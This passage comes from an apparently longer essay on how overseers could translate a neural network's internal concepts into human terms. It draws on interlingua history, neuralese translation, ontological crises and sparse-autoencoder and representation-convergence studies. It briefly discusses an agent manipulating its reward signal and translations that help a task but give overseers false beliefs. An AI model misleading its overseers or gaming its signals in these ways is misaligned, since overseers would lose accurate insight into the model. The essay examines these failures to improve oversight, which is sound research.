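In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster initially solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

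Schut and colleagues found it hard to state exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common. They suggested that a truly new concept might need a new word, because any description in existing words would make it sound like a familiar idea. The grandmasters' progress suggests people may learn part of such a concept before anyone can describe it.

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. One of the failures involved giving up material to gain space. According to the preprint, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but rejected its move in a later puzzle for the same concept.

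The study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, is too small to show how often people can learn such concepts. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results. The later puzzles may also have been easier for some concepts, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

The grandmasters may instead have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers thought this less likely with such experienced players, but they had no comparison group to rule it out. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's positions with random ones. In a similar test with people, some grandmasters would see AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

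Even a larger study of this kind would face Quine's problem, because it would compare only the moves people and AlphaZero choose. A grandmaster who solves every puzzle might be using a different idea from AlphaZero's that leads to the same moves. This may not matter to someone who wants to play better chess, but an overseer would need to know whether the two ideas still lead to the same moves in positions nobody has tested.

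## Third view: translate for a purpose, without a universal code

The first two views disagree about whether people and machines share a set of concepts. According to the third view, a translator often doesn't need to know. A mapping between two sets of concepts needs to preserve only the distinctions that a particular task depends on, so people should build and test it for that task. The guard at the loading bay wants to know whether the van is still there. A mapping that reliably tells "in the bay" from "gone" is good enough for this, even if it gets everything else in the network wrong or nobody can say whether the network represents vans or stages of vans.

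On this reading of the history, the interlingua builders tried to cover too many subjects and languages at once. Some teams that limited the subject matter or how the source texts were written produced useful translations.

### How many mappings an overseer needs

An interlingua saves work when people want to translate many languages into many others. Oversight has one target, human understanding. Ten models need ten mappings into human concepts, while a common code would require 11, ten into the code and one out of it. Nobody has to translate one model's activations into another's, so most of the n(n − 1) direct translation modules that an interlingua was meant to replace are unnecessary here.

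Evans and Pool (2003), in *Interlingual Technology Preview*, note that an interlingua generally becomes more useful as the number of source or target languages grows. They think it can be particularly valuable for a company that writes in one language and publishes in many, since the program can analyse each text once and use the result for every target language. An overseer instead has many sources, the models, and one target, English. With or without a common code, people have to work out what each model's activations stand for, which is the hard part. A common code would save effort only on the last step, translating from the code into English.

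The argument depends on the overseer having few questions. If each mapping serves a single question, 10 models and 20 questions require 200 mappings. With a common code, 10 mappings into it and 20 procedures for reading answers from it might be enough. A safety team that wants to be able to ask a model anything is therefore closer to the interlingua builders' position.

### KANT and controlled English

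Evans and Pool consider KANT (Knowledge-based Accurate Natural-language Translation) the most successful interlingua project at producing usable translations. It began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. Caterpillar, a heavy machinery maker, approved the system for translating its manuals from English into French in 1996 and into Spanish in 1997.

KANT used a formal notation as its interlingua. To make the analysis manageable, the developers restricted what Caterpillar's authors could write. The authors used a controlled language called Caterpillar Technical English and worked with a program that checked each sentence in three ways:

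1. It compared the words with an approved technical vocabulary.
2. It checked whether the sentence fitted a restricted grammar. If not, the author had to rewrite it.
3. If the sentence still had more than one reading, the program could show the alternatives to the author, who chose one. The program stored the choice with the text for use in translation.

For example, "Inspect the pump with the gauge" could mean that the mechanic should use a gauge to inspect the pump, or should inspect the pump that has a gauge. The author knows which meaning is right and can resolve the ambiguity once for every target language.

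Distributed Language Translation had also planned to question authors, and one worry was that there would be too many questions. KANT's vocabulary and grammar removed many ambiguities before any question was necessary. The Grenoble group's program could not use a partial analysis when a later stage failed. KANT's checker dealt with this problem by returning any sentence the program could not analyse to someone who could change it.

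The restrictions made writing harder. In *Source Language Diagnostics for MT*, Mitamura, Baker and colleagues (2003) studied logs of more than 180,000 sentences to find the rewrites that gave writers the most difficulty, then built a tool that correctly identified the problem with a sentence in 90.2% of cases.

KANT is good evidence that an interlingua can work in industry when a company controls both the subject and the writing. People overseeing a neural network can limit the questions they ask about it, but they can't have its activations rewritten the way a company can have its documents rewritten.

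### Speech translation for travellers

In the 1990s C-STAR, an international consortium of speech translation researchers, restricted the subject of conversations rather than their wording, since a traveller telephoning a hotel will not use controlled English. Several of its members translated conversations about travel through a shared interlingua called the Interchange Format.

The format recorded what the speaker was trying to do and left out most of the wording. "How much is the room?" and "Could you tell me what a room costs?" were both recorded as a customer's request for the price of a room. The generator then produced a normal way to ask for the price in the other language.

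This loses the difference in politeness, but the hotel clerk can still answer the question. Vauquois had given up his pivot partly because it lost the wording of the source, which mattered for scientific prose. For a hotel booking, the dates, the price and the type of room matter much more than the wording. The format would be of little use for translating a political argument, and its designers had to add new actions and concepts for each new subject.

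### Abstract Wikipedia, where people write in the code

Abstract Wikipedia avoids analyzing ordinary language because volunteers write its articles directly in the code. Denny Vrandečić proposed the project in *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (2020), along with a library of functions that anyone could use or add to. Software would turn the code into an article in the reader's language.

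Falk (2025), in *Wikilambda the Ultimate*, describes the project's three main components. A constructor defines a kind of statement and has slots to fill in. Content is a constructor with its slots filled. A renderer is a function that turns content into text in a particular language. In a simplified notation, one piece of content might be:

```
Rank(subject: San Francisco, position: 4, measure: population,
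     among: cities, place: California)
```

An English renderer could produce "San Francisco is the fourth-largest city in California by population", and a German one "San Francisco ist nach Einwohnerzahl die viertgrößte Stadt Kaliforniens". If another city overtakes San Francisco, an editor can change the rank in one place for all languages.

The project only partly fits the third view. It restricts the kind of writing, since an encyclopedia mostly states facts, but it aims to cover every subject in hundreds of languages. Falk therefore places it in the long history of attempts to create a perfect language, and thinks that even bland facts depend on the language that expresses them. One of Falk's examples is "San Francisco is the cultural centre of Northern California". Speakers of Jaminjung, an Australian language, describe directions by the flow of the Victoria River and have no concept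 of north, so Falk asks whether Northern California would be upstream or downstream. A renderer could explain "north" in a longer phrase, but somebody would have to work out that phrase for Jaminjung.

Wikimedia opened Abstract Wikipedia for public preview in March 2026, initially only on the project's own site. The project reached 500 content pages on April 6 and 1,000 on April 10, according to Wikimedia's list of milestones. In May, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) named the Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian Wikipedias as possible test sites for the articles.

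In July, contributors began formally discussing whether and how the project should continue. Wikifunctions' *Project chat*, a discussion page for the function library, contains some of the arguments. One participant noted that the Wikimedia Foundation had expected the first articles in 2023, while another thought it was too early to judge a project four months after its release. At the end of July, a contributor wrote that few functions worked for languages other than English. Another said they had almost never found an article fully available in German or French. Some articles repeated the same words in every sentence, where a human writer would use pronouns.

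The early page count suggests that volunteers can write in the code. It seems harder to find people who know each language well and can also write its renderers. Abstract Wikipedia does not need the analyser that held back earlier interlinguas, but it still needs a generator for every language.

### Matching the beliefs that messages produce

KANT, the travel systems and Abstract Wikipedia all use an interlingua, but a mapping can also be built without a common code. The DLT team moved toward this approach when it turned to aligned texts. However, no natural collection of human translations exists for a network's messages.

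In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein found a way to translate without such a collection. They trained neural networks to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers, a code they called "neuralese". In one game, the networks had to get two cars across a junction, and neither could see the other. It was unclear from the numbers whether the networks were reporting their exact positions at every step or only announcing when they entered and left the junction.

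The researchers also had records of people playing the same games and sending each other messages in English. They could not simply pair messages from similar situations, because a person and a network might choose to communicate different things. Instead, they treated two messages as having the same meaning if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation:

```
belief(z, b) = P(a | z, b)

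mismatch(z, h) = average of D( belief(z, b) ‖ belief(h, b) )
```

Here *z* is the network's message and *h* is a human phrase. The sender observes *a* and the listener observes *b*. The first line gives the probability that the sender is in each possible situation, which the researchers calculated from how likely a sender in that situation is to send the message. In the second line, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The average is over the situations where the messages are likely to occur. The translator chooses the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

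Suppose a network sends a certain message mainly when its car is just short of the junction. If people typically write "almost there" in that position, the two messages produce similar beliefs and the translator pairs them. The method can also find a good match that people rarely use. If most players give their position relative to their goal, but the network and a few players give it relative to the map, the translator will choose those few players' phrases.

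#### Why a useful translation can be misleading

Andreas and colleagues use an imaginary game with three shapes to show what is wrong with simply choosing whichever phrase makes the listener act correctly. One shape is a large hexagon, one is small and also has many sides, and one is large and has few sides. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, while the listener's has only the words "many" and "few", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the speaker's shape.

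If the speaker says "hexagon", the translation "many" leaves the listener with two candidates of different sizes. The translation "few" makes the listener think of the wrong shape, but that shape is large, so the listener pulls the correct lever. A translator trained only to win the game would therefore choose "few", while one trained to match beliefs would favour "many", which is incomplete but true.

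An overseer needs the second kind of translation. When people build a mapping for a purpose, that purpose has to include giving the reader true beliefs about the network. Success at the task is not a substitute for this. It also isn't enough for a report to match what people already believe, since they may be wrong.

Andreas and colleagues proved that matching beliefs also limits how much task performance can suffer. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in average reward. In the hexagon example, the mismatch is about 0.69, which gives a limit of 1.18. This guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the mismatch would have to be 0.005 or less.

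#### How well it worked

In two simpler games, a speaker had to identify one of two colours or one of two pictures of birds. Matching beliefs worked better than choosing phrases at random or choosing the phrase most likely to occur in the same situation. In the colour game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with human descriptions.

The driving game was harder. The researchers gave a simulated listener a translated message and two possible situations, and the listener had to choose which situation the message came from. It chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 77% when the messages came from people. Translation worked somewhat better in the game itself, where pairs that used the translator earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for two networks that shared a code.

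A result of 57% is far too low for oversight, though the translator could choose only from phrases that people had used in about 400 recorded games. This also kept it from describing anything the players had never mentioned. The experiment is better evidence for the criterion than for this translator, because matching beliefs did better than the alternatives in all three games.

### Making two models simulate each other

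Andreas and colleagues needed human messages to compare with the network's. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method that compares the structure of two world models directly. It addresses what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal refers to things in its old model of the world that are missing from a new one, and the agent has to work out what the goal now means. The program that stops representing carbon atoms as basic objects faces a similar problem.

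Defining the agent's goal in terms of what its sensors show would avoid the crisis, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the agent's surroundings, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may manipulate the signal.

The proposal is to find a map, φ, that translates each state in the new model into probabilities for states in the old one, and another map, ψ, that goes the other way. Each model should be able to simulate the other with the help of these maps. The method chooses φ and ψ to make this sum as small as possible:

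```
  Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψ T₀ˣ φ)  +  D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ)
+ Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ ψ)  +  D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ)
```

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. T contains a model's predictions about which state will follow each action *x*, and A contains what the sensors show in each state. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all the states.

Read from right to left, the product ψ T₀ˣ φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. The first term compares this result with the new model's prediction. The second compares the sensor readings predicted for the state before and after translation. The other two terms make the same comparisons in the opposite direction.

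#### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost cell has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells.

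A program started with random maps and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs was:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Value for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

To value a new cell, the agent takes the average value of the old cells it corresponds to, weighted by their probabilities. The fifth cell corresponds to the old right end, so it has a value of 1. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The program found the ends from the way the agent moves and what its sensors show, without being told which cells they were.

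The middle cell has no exact counterpart, so the map splits it almost equally between the two inner cells of the old model. This doesn't affect the original goal, because both of those cells have a value of 0. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the new second cell would have a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would then count standing in the middle cell as partly satisfying its goal, which its programmers never intended.

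The map is also poor at predicting movement inside the corridor. Moving right from the second of the five cells should take the agent to the third. In the old model, the same move leads from cell 2 to cell 3, but translating this back with ψ gives a probability of 0.715 to the fourth cell and only 0.283 to the third. The map is therefore reliable for finding the right end but not for locating the agent between the ends. This supports the third view's advice to test a mapping on the task people need it for.

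De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same actions and sensors, and that each has a finite list of states. An overseer has no such list for a trained network and would first have to find the network's states among its activations.

### Cases that nobody has tested

A mapping that works on known cases may fail on new ones, which are often the cases oversight is meant to catch. Suppose engineers fit a mapping to thousands of videos of the loading bay, checking each time whether the van was there. In these videos, every van that leaves uses the front gate. The mapping may have picked out a state that tracks whether anything has passed through that gate. If so, when a van first leaves by the back gate, the guard will read that it is still in the bay, even if the network represents it as gone.

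Good average results can hide a bad translation in a rare situation. Andreas and colleagues' guarantee concerns an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs. If a translation is perfect in 9,999 out of 10,000 equally common situations and has a mismatch of 5 in the last one, the average mismatch is only 0.0005. The guarantee then limits the average loss of reward to about 0.03, but the overseer may have needed an accurate translation in that last situation.

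KANT suggests a partial reply. Its checker did not have to handle every English sentence, because it could reject those outside the controlled language. A mapping could likewise give no answer when an activation is unlike those in its tests, and leave the decision to a person. This helps only if unfamiliar cases produce unfamiliar activations, and the activations for a van leaving by the back gate might look ordinary.

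Engineers can also test how the network uses the state that the mapping reads. With activation patching, they could replace that state with one from a video in which the van has gone, and check whether the network stops predicting that the van will reappear. De Blanc's method has a similar advantage because it compares the results of every action in every state, including combinations of moves the agent has never tried. But engineers can run only a small share of the possible tests on a large network.

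A common code could have the same problem, since people would also have to use known cases to fit each model's mapping into it. It would have an advantage if different systems tend to form the same concepts. A mapping between two versions of the same concept is more likely to keep working in a new situation than one that depends on a coincidence in the test videos.

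## Do separate encoders arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers can test whether different systems form the same concepts by giving several independent encoders the same material and comparing the results. The encoders may be people who label words with concepts, or networks that turn pictures and sentences into activations. On the first view, good encoders should mostly agree, while on the second they should agree only as far as they share a language, a training task or a purpose.

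### People who labelled the same English sentences

Around 2004, six research sites took part in Interlingual Annotation of Multilingual Text Corpora (IAMTC), a project to mark up news articles with their meanings as a resource for machine translation. The articles had first appeared in Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, but the annotators worked from English translations.

Up to ten trained annotators linked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to concepts in an ontology called Omega. Omega combined WordNet, a database of English word senses, with Mikrokosmos, an ontology built for interlingua translation. The annotators also chose a semantic role for each argument of a verb, such as the agent who performs an action.

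An annotator could choose several concepts for one word, so two annotators could agree in part. Suppose that for the word "price" one annotator chooses {COST} and another chooses {COST, MONETARY_VALUE}. A simple count would treat this as a disagreement. Passonneau, Habash and Rambow (2006), in *Inter-annotator Agreement on a Multilingual Semantic Annotation Task*, used a measure that gives partial credit:

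```
similarity = (concepts in both sets / concepts in either set) × m

m = 1    if the two sets are identical
    2/3  if one set contains the other
    1/3  if they overlap but neither contains the other
    0    if they have nothing in common
```

In the example, the sets share one concept out of two, and the larger set contains the smaller, so the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. If the first annotator had chosen {COST, PAYMENT}, the similarity would be only 1/9, because each annotator would have chosen a concept that the other left out.

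The measure also corrects for chance. It compares the average distance between annotators (1 minus the similarity) with the distance that random choices would produce:

```
agreement = 1 − (observed distance / distance expected by chance)
```

If the observed distance averages 0.40 and chance would give 0.95, agreement is 0.58. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

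The annotators agreed best on the concepts from WordNet. The same people annotated the same sentences with both sets of concepts, so the choice of concepts affected how well they agreed. But WordNet's better score is weak support for a language-neutral code, because WordNet lists the senses of English words and the texts were in English.

Passonneau and colleagues were more hopeful. Agreement rose with practice, and their results suggested a strong learning effect early in the project, so longer training or clearer instructions might have raised the scores further. Agreement reached through training would be enough for a working interlingua, where it doesn't matter whether the encoders shared the concepts from the start or learned them as a convention. But it is weaker evidence for the first view, which predicts that people will reach much of this agreement without instruction.

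All the texts were in English, so the project did not test whether someone reading an article in the original Japanese would choose the same concepts as someone reading it in Hindi. Differences between languages could add to the disagreement that annotators already had when working only in English.

The Universal Networking Language came closer to such a test, because each group encoded documents from its own language. Boguslavsky's *Some Controversial Issues of UNL* (2005) reported on the documents that 16 language groups had produced since 1996. The code had developed dialects that were growing further apart, even though all the groups had the same specifications. Every generator did much better on documents encoded by its own team than on those from other teams.

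The groups also belonged to different schools of linguistics, so the differences between their languages may not be the main cause. Programmers may also have tested each generator mostly on their own team's documents. Even so, the dialects show that encoders who shared a notation still used it differently. Boguslavsky saw a conflict between making the code rich enough to express what its users needed and keeping it simple enough for everyone to use in the same way. The groups had already found it too poor to express some meanings adequately, but each new distinction would give them another opportunity to disagree.

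### Two dictionaries for the same network

Researchers can control the comparison much more tightly with networks, since they can train two encoders that differ only in their random starting values. They have done this with sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a table of learned weights to get one score for each feature. In a common design called TopK, the encoder keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has a direction for each feature, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to make this sum as close as possible to the original activation. People or language models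 then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how blue a shape is and one for how square it is, and a blue square produces (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square" needs two active features, with scores of 3 and 4. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), which would be labelled "blue square", that feature alone rebuilds the same activation with a score of 5. Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the one with fewer active features.

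#### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both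 cases.

By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of where it was active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might never learn that the network distinguishes such citations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

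#### Stable features and shared planes

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, an older language model, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the design of the autoencoder:

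| Design | Active features at a time | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU dictionaries agreed most closely but explained less of the activations. The share of unstable features in the TopK design fell with longer training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

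When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features, the rebuilt activations also became much worse, as did GPT-2's predictions when it used them. Removing four times as many unstable features had little effect. Labels for the unstable features often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. This makes the low overlap less worrying for an overseer, although a rare feature that matters little on average could matter a great deal in one case.

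Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of the space of activations. They behaved somewhat like the axes of two surveyors mapping the same field, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. The surveyors have no axis in common, but either can convert the other's coordinates. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features they knew, though they did not show that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

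They also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the resulting features were stable, yet automatic labels for them could still score well. A convincing label is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned, so researchers need to check whether the feature reappears in another training run.

#### Changing the size of the dictionary

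Adding features to a dictionary might eventually produce the full list of a network's concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features that helped the smaller dictionary rebuild activations more accurately contained information it had been missing, while those that reduced accuracy repeated information it already had.

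Larger dictionaries contained both new features and narrower versions of features from smaller dictionaries. In one with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". In earlier work by another team, a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as characters, had split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

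Some features in the larger dictionaries combined several old ones, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". To split such features into parts, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the features in a dictionary of 49,152. It represented each direction as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E and a few other things. A language model that saw only the labels of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts captured only 55% of the variation in the directions.

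Leask and colleagues found no size at which a dictionary contained every feature once and in its simplest form. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which fits the third view. They remain unsure whether a network has a single correct set of features that another method could find.

### What different networks treat as similar

Differences between two dictionaries for the same network may come from the dictionaries rather than the network. The Platonic representation hypothesis is about the networks themselves, and predicts that they will come to share the same pattern of similarities.

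Huh and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing image models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they used an image model's activations to find the ten other pictures nearest to the picture, and a language model's activations to find the ten other captions nearest to the caption. The pair's score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose own captions are among the ten nearest captions, so two matches give a score of 0.2. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs. Stronger language models agreed more with image models, which Huh and colleagues took as evidence of convergence.

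Several papers from 2026 have re-examined this evidence. They disagree about how much the networks share, partly because they measure different things.

#### Why size inflates the scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares all the similarities at once. For each model, researchers make a table of the similarity between every two items, then adjust it so that each row and column averages zero. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables. It equals 1 only if the models arrange the items in the same way, apart from the overall scale.

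*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with the width of a network, meaning how many numbers each activation contains, even if the two networks have nothing in common. With many numbers and few items, some will rise and fall together by accident. CKA squares these accidental correlations and adds them up, so averaging does not remove them.

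The size of the effect depends on how many independent directions the activations vary along. If this number is about *r* for one model and *s* for the other, then for *n* items the expected score of unrelated activations is:

```
CKA expected by chance = √(r × s) / (n − 1)
```

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of the formula. With 1,024 items and 100 directions in each model, chance alone gives a score of about 0.10. With 400 directions in each, chance gives about 0.39, which could be mistaken for a substantial discovery.

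Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually do not know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

#### Calibration against shuffled data

Gröger and colleagues corrected both effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. They proceeded as follows:

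1. They computed the score for the real pairs, taking the highest result over all layers if that was what they would report.
2. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeated exactly the same computation, including the search for the best layers.
3. They did this many times and set a threshold that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time.
4. They rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. Scores below the threshold also became 0.

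Suppose a small model scores 0.44 and a large one 0.60, with thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50. Rescaling gives (0.44 − 0.30) / 0.70 for the small model and (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 for the large one. Both equal 0.20, so the large model's apparent advantage came from its size.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement.

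Nearest-neighbour similarity remains after calibration partly because the chance score is the same for every model. Ten neighbours picked at random from 1,023 will match, on average, about 1% of another list of ten, however wide the networks are. Calibration therefore subtracts about the same small amount from every score.

Comparing neighbour lists is also a less demanding test than comparing distances. Suppose one model places an apple at a distance of 1 from a pear and 10 from a lorry, while in another the distances are 1 and 3. The pear is nearer in both models, so only a measure that uses distances registers the difference. Two models can therefore have the same neighbour lists but arrange the whole collection very differently, although models with the same arrangement must have the same neighbours.

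#### Larger collections need finer agreement

Even neighbour agreement is modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.135 for one image model and one language model on the original 1,024 pairs, so on average only one or two of the ten neighbours matched. When they searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 pairs in a collection of 15 million, the score fell to 0.008, or fewer than one match in a hundred.

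In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, so both models return it. In a large collection, the image model can return a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model returns a caption about the same make of car. Both results are reasonable, but they no longer match. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so size alone does not eliminate agreement.

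When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection but kept the number of neighbours at 1% of it (about ten for a collection of 1,024), agreement between image and language models stayed about the same. They concluded that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for a set of pictures in known categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. They then checked whether image and language models ranked all pairs of items by distance in the same order. The two kinds of model agreed only 51–58% as much as two image models did. Among pictures of the same category, the figure was 77–85%, which fits less well with the idea that the models agree on categories and differ on details.

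They also repeated the original test with newer language models. The upward trend did not continue when they measured capability by performance on reasoning tests, but it partly continued when they used two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

#### The dispute over global structure

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore looks for a global measure that also ignores exact distances.

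They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. A collection of 1,024 items needs 1,023 links. If two models' trees share many links, the models have part of the structure connecting the whole collection in common, even if the lengths of the links differ. This similarity also remained after calibration and generally grew with model size.

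You and colleagues then gave less credit to links whose lengths differed. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's credit to 0.39. Agreement on neighbours fell to 39% of its original level, and agreement on trees to 35%. They argue that networks increasingly group the same items together, both locally and globally, but that the distances between items match much less closely.

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the trees do not capture much global structure, because the shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, so the result mostly repeated the agreement on nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

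Shi and colleagues also questioned the loss of the global trend. When calibration uses the highest score over all layers, its threshold follows the layers with the highest chance scores. In some model families, this threshold grows faster than the score. For the first LLaMA models, the correlation between CKA and size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. For the Pythia models, whose scores grew faster than the threshold, it hardly changed. When the team compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested.

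Global convergence therefore remains an open question, but this comparison is not strong evidence for it. It included only three sizes of LLaMA model. For another family, preparing the activations differently reversed the trends at the middle layers, both for nearest neighbours and for CKA. A trend that depends on such choices is a poor basis for predicting how future models will represent the world.

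Shi and colleagues also think that the fall in neighbour agreement on large collections is at least partly due to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would not dispute that this made their test finer, but the fall is still evidence about the models. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 pictures to 16,384, agreement between copies of one language model trained from different seeds hardly changed, while agreement between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

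The distances in the models could all be in the same order and differ only in how they are stretched, as in the example of the apple, pear and lorry. Shi and colleagues looked for a stretching that would make the distances in image and language models match. It removed almost none of the difference beyond what a simple change of scale and starting point removed, so the order of the distances differs too.

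### What an overseer could read from neighbours

Suppose people have described thousands of moments at the loading bay, and the overseer also has the network's activation for each. The overseer can then compare any new activation with the ten nearest known ones. If all ten come from moments when a van was in the bay, the network is probably representing something similar now. This works only if nearby activations come from moments that people describe in similar ways, at least roughly. Image and language models agree on broad categories, which is a reason to expect this, although the tests compared networks with one another and not with people. The overseer would have to check the method on cases where the answer is known.

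The overseer might not be able to tell one van from another. An image model may group cars by angle, and a language model may group them by make. Similarly, a network that predicts video may group vans by position and movement, while the guard cares about who owns them. The ten neighbours would then be good matches by the network's grouping but wouldn't help answer the guard's question.

An activation's neighbours also do not show which shared property places them close together. If the gate is always closed when a van is in the bay, the activation may be near the others because of the van, the gate or both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis, that agreement between networks does not by itself establish what their representations are about. It suggests studying how a network uses its representations in a task, which engineers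 could do for the loading bay with activation patching.

Low agreement on neighbours would not show that a human concept is missing. Neighbour lists depend on everything in an activation, so two networks might both represent whether a van is present while the weather or the light determines most of their neighbours. The natural latents theorem concerns one shared variable at a time, which these tests do not measure. An overseer who wants to know whether a van is present could look for that variable alone.

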